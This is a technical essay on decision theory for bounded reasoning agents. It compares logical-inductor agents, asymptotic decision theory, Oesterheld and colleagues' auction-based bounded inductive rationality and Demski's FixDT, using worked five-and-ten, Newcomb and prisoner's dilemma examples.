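Benson-Tilsen's proposal for training inductors uses a fixed series of programs, A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on. They all follow the same instructions, but each runs the market for one day longer than the one before. A_n learns by calculating what the earlier programs did. In a later index of posts, Benson-Tilsen calls these earlier agents "logically previous". They come earlier in the order of computation, and none of them needs to have existed physically.

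The proposal gives each trader an extra input, an action that the agent might take that day. The trader returns the bets it would make about a string of bits describing the world if the agent took that action. A_n then works roughly as follows.

1. For each action available on day 1, it gives that action to all the traders, collects their orders and finds prices. This produces a separate set of prices for each action.
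2. It uses each set to calculate the expected utility of that action. The action with the highest figure is the one that A_1 took.
3. It keeps the bets that the traders made when their input was A_1's actual action. Budgeter uses only these bets to work out how much each trader has left.
4. It does the same for each later day, and on day n it outputs the best action.

The agent no longer calculates an action's value as a ratio of two prices, so it avoids dividing by a price near zero. According to Benson-Tilsen, the prices for the actions taken form a universal inductor even when the traders know the agent's actual actions.

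The prices for the other actions have no such guarantee, and the rich trader from the five-and-ten problem can still mislead the agent. Whenever the agent takes the $5, step 3 drops the trader's false forecast for "take 10", so the trader never loses money on it. Benson-Tilsen expected this sort of failure, saying the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen offered the scheme as a natural baseline for other proposals.

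The scheme doesn't resolve the conflict over the safe either. It gives the traders every predecessor's action, but they still have to determine which predecessors were in a similar position. On day 1,000, the trader that follows cubes and the trader that follows multiples of 10 can both have good records.

### Models with a place for the agent

Asymptotic decision theory, devised in late 2016, is another way to get information about untaken actions. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a version in which the agent has a finite list of strategies, such as "always take the $5", and a finite list of models called embedders. An embedder is a function, possibly randomized, that takes a strategy and returns a payoff scaled between 0 and 1.

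Each day the agent first puts every embedder through a "reality filter". It uses the logical inductor to estimate the payoff the embedder gives when the agent's own program is the input, and compares this with the inductor's estimate of the real payoff. If the two differ by more than a small margin, which shrinks over time, the agent ignores the embedder that day. For each embedder that passes, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff. It then picks the embedder whose best strategy has the highest expected payoff and follows that strategy.

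This rule is optimistic, but the filter corrects it. If an embedder keeps predicting more than the agent receives, its forecasts for the agent's own program are wrong and it stops passing the filter. The agent also doesn't need to explore, because the output of an embedder on "always take the $10" is a mathematical fact that the market can check even if Emmy has never taken the $10. A trader that keeps betting on an output of 0 therefore loses money.

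The method can also handle the earlier problem with the weak predictor, in which Emmy gets the note she takes plus $100 times the market's price for "A_n = 5". Exploration led her to settle for about $11 in that problem. Suppose an embedder uses the strategy both as the source of Emmy's action and as what the market forecasts. It returns $105 for "always take the $5" and $10 for "always take the $10", so if Emmy relies on it, she takes the $5 and gets $105.

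Her list might also contain a second embedder, which changes Emmy's action but leaves the market forecasting the real Emmy. Both embedders give the same payoff when the input is her own program, so both pass the filter. If p is the price of "A_n = 5", the second one predicts 10 + 100p dollars for always taking the $10, which is more than $105 when p is above 0.95. Emmy therefore takes the $5 exactly when p is below 0.95, which makes "A_n = 5" another self-referring sentence like χ_n. As a result, p tends to 0.95, she takes the $5 about 95 per cent of the time, and she averages about $100.25, although both embedders predict $105. The two models differ over whether the market's forecast counts as part of her decision, and she can't distinguish them by her actual payoffs.

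*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* contains a similar case in the game of chicken. Swerving is worth 0.8, driving straight when the opponent swerves is worth 1, and a crash is worth 0. Two embedders that pass the filter each give a predicted payoff of 0.81, but the agent appears to end up with 0.729. This may be a counterexample to the theory's main open conjecture, which is that the agent eventually does as well as the best strategy for any embedder that keeps passing the filter, provided that every embedder on the list is "regret-free". An embedder is regret-free if, in it, the agent never does better in the long run by choosing the strategy that suits some other embedder. Nobody had shown that both embedders in the chicken example meet this condition.

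### When asymptotic decision theory does well

The theory requires a good embedder on its list and quick feedback, meaning that each day's payoff is known to within a small interval by the next day. The list must also be finite. Suppose it contains an embedder in which pressing a button gives one electric shock and then a reward forever, another in which the reward comes after two shocks, and so on without end. An optimistic agent keeps pressing the button, because after any number of shocks there is still an embedder on the list in which the next press leads to the reward. A commenter suggested penalizing more complicated embedders, as some learning algorithms do when they have infinitely many options.

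Even with a finite list, the theory evaluates each choice separately and has no natural way to handle a plan with several steps. The original version included a theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list, but the theorem required payoffs to vary continuously with the strategy, and both strategies and payoffs to converge. These conditions excluded most games, including predicting a given sequence of bits.

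The proof of the theorem also contained a mistake. Suppose the agent must match the move of an opponent who chooses independently but with the same probabilities. "Always A" and "always B" both get a payoff of 1. The proof assumed that an agent that finds them equally good will settle on one of them. But the agent may mix them half and half, and then the moves match only half the time. One of the theory's inventors accepted this in the discussion, but thought that a corrected theorem might still be possible.

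Another example shows how fragile any such guarantee is. Omega predicts which of two boxes an agent with a particular decision theory will take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. The agent can calculate afterwards what the other box contained, so it keeps valuing each box at about $500. It switches unpredictably between them and gets about $5 on average, while a bystander who always takes the plain box gets about $500. The problem might be called unfair to the agent, even though the payoff depends only on which box a person takes. A definition of fairness has to exclude this case without excluding every problem that contains a predictor.

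Asymptotic decision theory also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski designed a variant, averaging decision theory, partly to fix this. It scores each strategy by its average result over a training sequence of cases. If Omega asks for the $10 in half of them, paying averages $45, as before, and the agent pays. But if we choose a sequence in which Omega asks in 95 cases out of 100, paying loses $4.50 on average, and the agent refuses. The same request for $10 could belong to either sequence. Demski concluded that the method leaves the hard work to whoever chooses the sequence.

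He credits Jack Gallagher with a criterion that rules this out. We may describe a decision problem as a sequence to judge how well an agent learns, but the agent shouldn't know which sequence we chose or depend on it, so it has to find the relevant cases itself.

### Practice before the first real trial

In 2019 Demski argued that a capable agent would find many of those cases by thinking. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can play thousands of games in their head before the first real one. They are limited by thinking time, since they already have enough experience to know the rules. An agent that can work out which imagined situations resemble its own has "lots of tries" before it acts. In Demski's phrase, all games are repeated games in logical time, even if the agent plays only once in physical time.

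Demski supported this with an analogy to prediction. An agent ultimately needs to act well, but it can learn a lot by predicting what it will see, because predictions give it plenty of feedback and good predictors tend to make good decisions. He thought mathematical reasoning could help in a similar way, because an agent that tests its methods on calculations it can finish learns which methods to trust on those it can't.

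Kosoy objected that he was describing what happens inside an agent without saying what the agent would gain from it. She wanted a criterion that learning theory could state and prove, typically a regret bound, which is a limit on how much reward an agent loses compared with the best policy while it learns. If an agent makes up mathematical puzzles for itself, we should be able to specify how much better it does as a result. She also rejected his suggestion that agents studied by learning theory can't get things right on the first try. If the theory proves that something is impossible, no agent can do it, whatever method it uses.

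Her alternative was an agent connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose Emmy's safe follows a short program that takes a week to run. She can learn this from a few days of watching the safe, but the program always finishes too late for her to use its answer. A much longer program gives the same answers in a second. Learning directly that the safe follows the long program would take far more days of watching, because there are so many long programs. But in her spare time, Emmy can run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. She then combines the two discoveries and opens the safe on the right days.

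Kosoy thought this could become a precise requirement, with the number of real trials depending on the complexity of the physical hypothesis and the number of calculations on the complexity of the mathematical one. She had not worked out the details and called the idea "rather half-baked". Demski agreed that it would capture part of what he meant. He still wanted an account of how people judge the plausibility of mathematical sentences, and he valued logical induction for explaining this even if it didn't improve any regret bound.

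Kosoy also described a one-shot game that behaves like a repeated one. Two programs receive each other's source code and play the prisoner's dilemma. At every step, each must have an answer ready, and there is a small chance that the game ends and the current answers count. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and switch to whatever answer the simulated opponent gives. This is close to tit for tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. If both programs do this and the chance of ending is small enough, neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

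With her criterion, we could work out how much practice an agent needs, which we can't do with Demski's argument. Neither includes a rule for choosing what to practise on. The agent's prior still determines whether it expects two programs that agreed on a thousand inputs to agree on the next one.

### Decisions that happen once

Whether a decision occurs only once depends partly on how we describe it. Day 1,000 occurs only once, but it is also one of many multiples of 10 and one of many days on which Emmy faces a safe. A market can therefore give a sensible price to something that has never happened before by relying on traders that did well in similar cases, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

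A decision that can't be undone is harder. Researchers in reinforcement learning often ask only that an agent eventually behave well. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define a strong and a weak version of this standard. Roughly, the strong version requires the agent's prospects to approach the best possible ones in every computable environment, while the weak version requires this only on average over time. They prove that no agent can meet the strong version. Some agents can meet the weak one, depending on how they discount later rewards, but no computer can run these agents.

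Even these standards do little to rule out irreversible mistakes, because they compare the agent with the best anyone could do from its present position, however it got there. An agent that destroys everything it values on the first day can then count as optimal, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

An agent's own record is also a poor guide to fatal risks. Suppose a bridge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing and killing whoever is on it. About one agent in 200 survives fifty crossings, and every survivor has a record of fifty successes. In a survivor's market, traders that bet on a collapse have lost money fifty times. The record is some evidence that the bridge is safe, since few agents would survive fifty crossings of a dangerous one. But a collapse kills the agent, so the agent can never learn from one to stop crossing.

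Records of other agents can include fatal crossings, and so can simulations of the kind Demski and Benson-Tilsen have in mind. Emmy may therefore learn more about the bridge from predecessors that fell than from her own crossings. Simulations help only if the simulated bridge fails in the same way as the real one, which she may be unable to check without crossing.

### Disagreeing about a correlation

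Two agents with different records may group the same case differently, which can prevent them from cooperating. Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding together whether to pay $10 for an action that has no physical effect on a third program, C. They hope C will do something worth $50 to them, and they treat their own choice as evidence about C's. Alice gives C a 90 per cent chance of helping if they pay and a 30 per cent chance if they don't, so she expects paying to gain them $30, before subtracting the $10. Bob's figures are 50 and 45 per cent, so he expects it to gain them only $2.50.

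Each of them has one belief about how likely C is to help if they pay and another about how likely it is to help if they don't, and C's output will test at most one of these. If they pay, they find out whether C helps, but no fact settles how likely it was to help if they hadn't paid. Averaging their figures would ignore how each of them reached those figures.

One proposal is to compare the methods behind the estimates. If Alice and Bob each use a logical inductor, they can take the traders that have done best in each market and let them bet together on C. This takes little computation, but a trader may have done well only because its rivals were poor. A more thorough method is to start a new market with all the traders and give it every theorem that either agent has seen. Both methods assume that traders who bet well on other mathematical questions will also judge this correlation well.

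Running the merged market for longer could also defeat its purpose. If its prices reveal what C does, the decision to pay is no longer evidence about C, and Alice and Bob lose their reason to pay. This is the same problem as choosing too late a day, but it is harder to avoid because the best traders may be the ones that have already learned too much.

A deeper objection is that there may be no right answer for Alice and Bob to converge on. Their markets can agree on every mathematical fact and still disagree about choices neither of them makes. Suppose Alice considers binding herself to cooperate but doesn't, because her market predicts that Bob would respond badly. Bob's market predicts that he would have responded well. Since she never binds herself, neither prediction is tested, and they can miss the same opportunity indefinitely.

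Talking might not help, because even if Alice announces that she will cooperate when Bob says a certain word, Bob still needs a belief about how her program behaves after he says it. One researcher who makes this argument still thinks very capable agents would probably develop methods similar enough for them to cooperate, and puts the chance that they fail to cooperate for this reason at about 20 per cent.

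Another suggestion is that the agents agree to obey the result of some computation that neither has run yet, as people agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. They then don't have to predict each other in detail, since both can study the computation. But before Alice commits, she has to estimate how likely Bob is to commit if she does, which is the kind of correlation they disagreed about.

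## Letting competing strategies bid for the decision

Alice's and Bob's markets differ on actions that neither of them takes, so no result can show which market is right. An agent can avoid this problem by forming no beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues build their theory of bounded inductive rationality on this idea. Their agent follows competing strategies, each of which recommends one option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent learns from experience which strategies deliver the rewards they promise.

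The agent faces one decision problem a day. It picks one option from a finite list and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent doesn't pick. The problems and rewards may depend on the agent's own program, so the problems can include games against predictors. The agent is myopic, meaning it tries to maximize today's reward even if this lowers later ones.

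Oesterheld and colleagues use an example to show why full knowledge causes trouble here. An agent chooses between a sure reward of 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure reward and 0 if it gambles. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it were going to take the sure reward, it would know that the gamble was worth 1 and gamble instead. If it were going to gamble, it would know that the gamble was worth 0 and take the sure reward. So no omniscient agent can always pick the better option. But an agent that only counts the rewards it receives finds that the sure option brings 1/2 and the gamble brings nothing.

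### The two requirements

Each day the agent also estimates the reward it will get. The first requirement is that these estimates are not too high on average in the long run. If e_t is the estimate on day t and r_t is the reward, then for every margin ε > 0, the average of e_t − r_t over the first T days must eventually stay at or below ε. This requirement is weak by itself, because an agent that always estimates 0 meets it whatever it chooses.

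The second requirement is that the agent have evidence against any strategy it rejects on infinitely many days. The agent rejects a strategy on any day when the strategy promises more than the agent's estimate. Evidence that these promises are false comes from tests, which are days when the agent takes the option the strategy recommends. The strategy's record is the running total of reward minus promise over its tests, and this record must fall without limit over the days of rejection.

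An agent with low estimates will reject honest strategies, whose records don't fall, so it must raise its estimates to meet the second requirement. To meet the first, it must then earn roughly what it estimates. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements a "boundedly rational inductive agent". The definition is relative to a set of strategies, such as all those a computer can run in time proportional to n² on day n.

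The promises are needed because the agent may test strategies on different kinds of day. If it simply repeated whatever had brought high rewards, a rule psychologists call the law of effect, it could then favor a worse strategy. Suppose the options are numbers and the reward is the number picked. One strategy picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first on days when it can choose 0.2 or 0.4, and the second on days when it can choose 0.6 or 0.9, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse strategy looks better. With promises, the first strategy can promise 0.4 on the poor days and 0.9 on the rich ones, and deliver both. The second can't promise more than 0.6 on the rich days without falling short.

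Choosing the test days at random would also make the comparison fair, but the agent would need a source of randomness that its environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on such a source.

### How the auction works

An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction every day. Each strategy has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. All strategies also get a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually compete again.

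In this example, three strategies bid to make the five-and-ten choice. Honest Five recommends the $5 note and promises $5. Honest Ten recommends the $10 note and promises $10. Boaster recommends the $5 note but promises $10. Honest Five starts with $8, Honest Ten with $5 and Boaster with $12, and each gets a $1 allowance at the end of each day.

| Day | Honest Five bids | Honest Ten bids | Boaster bids | Emmy takes | Winner's gain or loss |
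| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $5 | $5 | $10 | $5 | −$5 |
| 2 | $5 | $6 | $8 | $5 | −$3 |
| 3 | $5 | $7 | $6 | $10 | +$3 |
| 4 | $5 | $10 | $7 | $10 | 0 |

Boaster wins twice and loses $8 in all. On day 3 Boaster has only $6 left, so Honest Ten wins by bidding all of its $7 and collects $10. From day 4 Honest Ten can afford to bid the full amount it promises. It then breaks even every day, and Boaster can at best tie with it.

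In the logical inductor version, a rich trader's false bet on the $10 note kept Emmy from ever taking it. The corresponding strategy in the auction would recommend the $10 note and promise nothing for it, so it would bid zero and have no effect on the other bids. To keep Emmy away from the $10 note, a strategy has to outbid Honest Ten. It does this by promising more than the $5 note is worth, so it loses money each time.

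A strategy can profit by promising slightly less than it can deliver. If Honest Ten promised $9 and no other strategy bid more, it would gain $1 a day. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compared this to ordinary competition. With enough strategies in the auction, another one will bid $9.50 or $10, and the profit disappears.

The accounts are also why the auction meets the two requirements. No strategy can bid more than it has, so no account goes below zero. The money that winners lose by bidding more than they collect must therefore come from allowances. In the example, strategies also had starting money, but in the paper they start with nothing. The total allowance grows more slowly than the number of days, so the average overestimate tends to zero or below.

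For the second requirement, take a strategy that the agent rejects infinitely often. If it stopped winning auctions, its allowance would build up until it could bid its full promise, and it would win on the next day the agent rejected it. So it must win infinitely often. Its total allowance keeps growing, yet each time the agent rejects it, its account holds less than it promises. It can only have lost that money by failing to deliver what it promised.

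### Paying for trials

The size of the allowance determines how often Emmy tries bad advice. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest numbering the strategies and paying strategy i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n, once n is greater than i. On a scale where the $10 note is worth 1, a strategy needs more than 0.5 to outbid Honest Five. If Honest Ten is tenth on the list, it needs about 5 × 10^22 days to save that much. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which also meets the paper's conditions, it would need only about 800 days.

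The faster rule also lets Emmy overestimate by more. Emmy's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which over the first million days is under 24 with the first rule but up to almost 3,300 with the second. Oesterheld described the same trade-off to Filan. Paying strategies quickly helps the agent find a good one sooner, but it also gives money to many useless ones, which the agent will still follow occasionally after it has found the good one.

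A logical inductor can test a new trader by starting it with a cent, which hardly moves any price, and letting its wealth grow if it is right. Emmy can't test a new strategy this way, because she can't follow it only slightly. Oesterheld compares the two cases to a forecaster and a friend who gives advice. We can check whether a forecaster is reliable while ignoring his forecasts, but if a friend says we should exercise more and we don't, we never find out whether he was right.

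### What the agent is guaranteed to learn

The most useful theorem concerns guaranteed rewards. Suppose that on each day t one option is certain to bring at least L_t if the agent takes it, and that an efficient strategy can identify the option and calculate L_t. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of L_t. The proof uses the strategy that recommends this option and promises L_t. The reward is never less than promised, so the strategy's record never falls and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some day on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least L_t, and its rewards must on average be at least as high as its estimates.

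In the problem with the gamble, the theorem implies that the agent takes the sure 1/2 on almost all days. In the problem with Omega's plain and shiny boxes, asymptotic decision theory got about $5 a day, but an agent that meets the two requirements gets at least $10, because "take the shiny box and expect $10" is always an accurate promise.

A second theorem covers lotteries. If an option's rewards are independent random draws, and an efficient strategy can identify the option and calculate its average reward each day, the agent almost surely earns at least that much on average.

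Bets on pi need a different argument because nothing about them is random. Let the agent choose on each day t between a known reward x and a bet that pays 1 if binary digit number 2^t of pi is a 1. That digit is presumably too remote for the agent to predict. A strategy that always recommends the known reward and promises x keeps its promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another strategy always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent's test days are unrelated to the digits, this strategy wins about half its tests, and its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent's estimate must therefore also eventually be at least 0.49, and the same argument works for 0.499 and so on. For its rewards to match these estimates, the agent has to take the bet on almost all days when x is clearly below 1/2, and the known reward when x is clearly above it.

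The general theorem requires that no efficient method, including the agent's own way of choosing test days, can pick out bets that pay above or below average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a definition of randomness under which no gambler with limited computing power can get rich by betting on the sequence. They don't say when the agent will start to bet sensibly, and it need not value remote digits at 1/2 on its first day.

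### Compared with a logical inductor

The auction is also much easier to run than the market, because the auctioneer only has to find the largest bid, while MarketMaker has to search for suitable prices. If every strategy takes O(n²) steps on day n, the auction takes n² steps times a factor that can grow as slowly as we like.

Apart from trivial cases, an agent has to use more computing power than the strategies it judges. If the agent were only as fast as its strategies, one of them could calculate what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject that strategy whenever its own estimate was below 1, but would never test it, because the strategy always recommends an option the agent doesn't take.

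*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces the earlier history of such auctions in machine learning through Eric Baum's "Hayek Machine", in which small agents bid under strict property rights. The paper interprets both logical induction and the newer theory as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that traders can't systematically beat the market.

Unlike the bidding theory, logical induction guarantees that prices converge and become coherent. Filan asked why good decisions wouldn't produce good beliefs too, since an agent's daily decision could be which price to name for a sentence. Oesterheld replied that such an agent would name a price of 1/2 for coin tosses on almost all days, but would also name every other price infinitely often, because some strategy recommends it. The paper leaves open whether a stronger requirement could also produce coherent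 beliefs.

The auction also depends on rewards being paid. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) observes that Oesterheld's examples, like Joseph Halpern's, depend only on questions that a finite calculation can settle, because the reward has to arrive at a fixed time. In a logical inductor, a share in a sentence that arithmetic never settles can still affect a trader's net worth, but a strategy whose reward depended on such a sentence would never recover its bid.

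### Newcomb's problem without counterfactuals

In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Emmy gets $10 for taking only the closed box and $1 for taking both. By the theorem on guaranteed rewards, she learns to take only the closed box. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally side with evidential decision theory in simple cases like this one. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) had already shown this for agents that repeat what brought high rewards in similar problems, a result he called trivial to prove.

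A causal decision theorist would object that Emmy leaves a dollar behind every day. This objection depends on what she would have got by taking both boxes while the closed one was full. She never experiences that, so the auction can't take it into account. The theory leaves such rewards undefined, so it is not neutral in the dispute.

Researchers who study repeated choices usually measure an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by following the best of a set of advisers if each option's payoff in each round had stayed the same. An agent can keep its average regret near zero if it randomizes in a way the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues give a variant of Newcomb's problem in which low regret is a bad goal. If p is the probability that the agent takes the first option, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2 and the second pays p/4 more than that. An agent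 that always takes the second option has no regret but earns only 0.25 per round, while one that always takes the first earns 0.75 per round with an average regret of 0.25.

The auction doesn't help Emmy when her payoff includes $100 times the market's price for "A_n = 5". If strategies can see the price before they bid, one of them can recommend taking the $10 and promise exactly the payoff she will get at that price. The promise is always accurate, so Emmy takes the $10 on almost all days and, as with exploration, ends up with little more than $10 instead of about $105.

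### Games between two such agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, Emmy's usual rule made her defect against B, the rewritten version of her program. If both programs instead choose by auction and always give the same output, Emmy gets $2 when she cooperates and $1 when she defects. A strategy that recommends cooperating and predicts $2 is always right, so she learns to cooperate even if nobody proves that the programs match.

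Cooperation is harder for agents that aren't exact copies. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a strategy that cooperates or defects depending on a pixel on the wall. If the other agent's strategies don't use the same pixel, this strategy can collect $3 by defecting while the other agent cooperates, and cooperation then breaks down.

The paper's folk theorem covers two agents that play the same game every day. Each player has a security level, which is the most it can guarantee by always taking one particular action. In the prisoner's dilemma this is $1, which a player gets by defecting. The theorem has two parts:

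- For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their security levels on average, there are two agents that meet the requirements and whose long-run play comes as close to that pattern as we like.
- If the agents' strategy sets include at least the simplest deterministic strategies, each player's average reward is at least its security level in the long run.

The proof of the first part shows how two agents could keep cooperating. Both always estimate $1.50, cooperate on 90 per cent of days, and use the rest for tests, on a shared schedule that their strategies can't predict. On a test day, one agent tests the strategies that promise it more than $1.50, while the other defects. The tested strategies get at most $1, so their records keep falling and the agent may reject them forever. Cooperation alone earns each agent an average of $1.80 a day, so their estimates of $1.50 aren't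 too high.

Both agents are myopic, so this result doesn't depend on fear of later punishment, unlike the usual folk theorems for repeated games. But the theorem is little help in predicting what will happen. The same method can also produce an outcome in which Emmy cooperates on almost all days while her opponent defects on 40 per cent of them, which gives her about $1.20 and her opponent about $2.40. The two agents also need a common schedule of tests, and it is unclear from the theorem how separate designers would arrive at one.

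Oesterheld told Filan that in some versions of the paper, the agents instead reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its action alone. This result assumes that the two agents' strategies can act independently. In his experiments the agents generally learned to defect, though their strategies were simple and didn't try to coordinate with the other side. He was unsure whether cooperation would arise without careful tuning.

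### Which of the four choices remain

Emmy no longer has to choose a sentence for her action. The auction selects the option her program takes, and the resulting reward goes to the winning strategy's account. She doesn't need conditional prices either, so she never divides by the small probability of an action she seldom takes.

For this to work, she needs repeated decisions, real trials, and a record of which strategy she followed each time. The theorems describe averages over an endless series of days and don't guarantee a good result on any particular day. If a strategy recommends crossing a dangerous bridge and keeps promising more than her estimate, the second requirement means she must test it, on the assumption that she will survive to record the result.

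The choice of day is still open. In the problem with the hidden bit, a strategy that sees the bit is 0 can recommend the $10 note and promise $10. It keeps its promise, so Emmy takes the note and averages $10 instead of a possible $57.50. She could hold the auction before she learns the bit and let the strategies bid on policies, but her designer would again have to decide how early to hold it.

Each strategy chooses which earlier cases count by bidding on the days it considers relevant and bidding nothing on the others. On day 1,000, which is both a multiple of 10 and a perfect cube, a strategy based on multiples of 10 could promise $9.09 for trying the safe, while one based on cubes would promise $5 for taking the $5 note. If both can afford their bids, the first wins, because the auction selects whichever comparison makes an option look best. If the safe opens on only 30 per cent of the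 days that belong to both groups, this is a mistake, and Emmy may keep making it, because those days become so rare that errors on them have no effect on her long-run average. A logical inductor would eventually correct its price on those days.

### Plans that take several days

The simplest way to make a myopic agent plan ahead is to treat a complete plan as one option and give the reward when the plan ends. This works if the agent can start afresh each time. For an agent that never starts afresh, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that strategies could promise the total of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. The strategy that won on day 100 would still receive small rewards on day 1,000. Oesterheld thought this would probably work but hadn't analysed it in detail. A strategy with a good hundred-day plan would have to bid less, because another strategy might win the auction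 on day 50 and ruin the plan.

Strategies could instead buy a whole series of actions for one price, but then it matters whether the owner has to sell when someone offers more. If the owner can refuse, a strategy that starts out rich can buy very long plans cheaply and use the income to keep better strategies out. If the owner has to sell, others can take the profit from a good plan halfway through. Suppose a plan pays $15 or $5 on day 3, depending on a coin toss on day 2. A sensible strategy would pay up to $10 for it on day 1. After heads, a rival buys the plan for $10.50 and collects $15. After tails, nobody makes an offer and the first owner collects $5. The first owner therefore gets $7.75 on average, so it bids no more than that, and the agent may choose another option worth $8. The owner could prevent this by making its bids depend on the coin, but it would then have to keep track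 of details that don't affect the plan's expected value on day 1.

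## Treating an action as a prediction that makes itself true

In the auction, Emmy estimates her reward but doesn't need to predict which note she will take. Another approach uses that prediction to choose the note. Suppose her designer connects her arm to the market, so that she takes the $10 note if "A_n = 10" costs more than 50 cents and the $5 note otherwise. Emmy then predicts which note she will take instead of comparing the two, and the wiring makes her prediction come true.

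### Two predictions that both come true

If a share of "A_n = 10" costs $1, Emmy takes the $10 and the sentence is true. If it costs nothing, she takes the $5 and the sentence is false. In both cases a share costs exactly what it will pay, so no trader can profit. By contrast, a high price makes the self-referring sentence χ_n false, and its price can settle at only one value.

Accuracy rules out most other prices. At 60 cents Emmy takes the $10, so the price is 40 cents too low, and traders profit by buying shares until it reaches $1. But "I take the $5" and "I take the $10" are both perfectly accurate when she believes them, so no measure of accuracy can favour one over the other. Her record doesn't favour either one. If she has correctly predicted taking the $5 every day for a thousand days, she would have been just as accurate had she predicted and taken the $10 every day.

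Logical induction doesn't resolve this. The order in which MarketMaker searches for prices may decide which note Emmy takes.

### Choosing the most valuable prediction

Demski (2023) proposes in *FixDT* that an agent should choose the consistent prediction it values most. The name, which Garrabrant suggested, is short for "fixed-point decision theory", and Demski credits much of the idea to Garrabrant and Eisenstat. The agent starts with a function b instead of a set of probabilities. For any probabilities p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is its opinion of which probabilities would then be correct. It adopts

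p* = the p that maximizes E_p(U) among those for which b(p) = p.

The condition b(p) = p means that the agent's holding a belief must not make that belief false. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b has the same value for every p, so only one p satisfies the condition.

Suppose Emmy's arm responds less abruptly. When "A_n = 10" costs x, she takes the $10 with probability 3x² − 2x³, and b describes this correctly.

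| Price of "A_n = 10" | Chance that she takes the $10 | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | $5.00 |
| $0.40 | 35% | $6.76 |
| $0.50 | 50% | $7.50 |
| $0.60 | 65% | $8.24 |
| $1 | 100% | $10.00 |

The price matches the chance at 0, 50 cents and $1. Emmy chooses a price of $1 and takes the $10. She evaluates taking it under beliefs in which she does take it, so she doesn't have to estimate what it would bring while nearly certain that she won't. She also doesn't need a list of possible actions, because an action is any part of the world that depends on her probabilities.

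FixDT also handles the problem in which Emmy gets the note she takes plus $100 times the market's price for "A_n = 5". Exploration and the auction both left her with little more than $10. With FixDT, she compares getting $105 if the price for "A_n = 10" is 0, $57.50 if it is 50 cents, and $10 if it is $1. She predicts that she will take the $5, and gets $105.

This requires the function b to be continuous and the possible sets of probabilities to form a suitably bounded space, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a consistent prediction. Demski treats continuity as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself. The agent also needs a search that is sure to find the consistent predictions, and b must roughly match how the world responds.

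If Emmy believes that another agent's chance of cooperating depends on hers, she can choose a prediction in which both cooperate. Demski thinks this is little better than what evidential decision theory offers. He knows of no proof that agents would learn to cooperate this way.

### Learning what responds to a prediction

Emmy observes only what happens at the probabilities she adopts, so a false b is hard to correct.

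Let T be the correct function, which follows the table, and let F be a false one that moves any price halfway towards 0. If Emmy gives them equal weight, b(x) is the average of T(x) and x/2, and the only consistent price is 0. She predicts that she will take the $5 and does so. T and F agree at a price of 0, so neither gains weight, and she makes the same choice every day. The same happens whenever F has more than a fifth of the weight.

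Demski compares this to a known weakness of futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by betting on their results. A large enough bet against an option can keep anyone from trying it, just as the rich trader's bets kept the agent from taking the $10.

If F starts with only a tenth of the weight, Emmy can adopt a price of about 94 cents. She then takes the $10 on nearly 99 per cent of days. This is much closer to T's forecast than to F's, so T gains weight and the price rises towards $1. In the same way, a price that starts near 0 falls towards 0. But a price slightly above or below 50 cents moves further from 50. At 60 cents, for example, she takes the $10 on 65 per cent of days, so experience raises the price.

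Demski concludes that an agent can probably learn the consistent predictions that attract its beliefs, but not the ones that repel them. He gives this as a reason for pessimism and doesn't claim to have proved it. Whether a prediction attracts beliefs doesn't determine how good it is, so an agent could learn a terrible prediction and miss an excellent one. If Emmy's arm took the $10 with probability x, every price would be consistent, but none would attract her beliefs.

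One remedy comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act out their own predictions and skew those predictions towards success. Emmy's designer could build an arm that takes the $10 with probability x + (1 − x)/10, where x is the price. The only consistent price is then $1. But the arm has to be biased towards the better note, so it makes part of the decision. Demski remarks that one might as well let the arm choose the best action outright.

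The designer could skew the predictions instead. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than the network forecasts, and it decides to publish forecasts 10 per cent below its honest ones. Viewers who notice can add the 10 per cent back. It is also doubtful whether the published numbers are still probabilities.

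This example raises the question of whether the world responds to the honest forecast or the published one. Emmy's designer settled this by connecting her arm to the price of one sentence on one day. FixDT doesn't determine which connection makes the decision hers. It would work just as well if her arm were connected to the previous day's price, or to the price of a sentence about program B.

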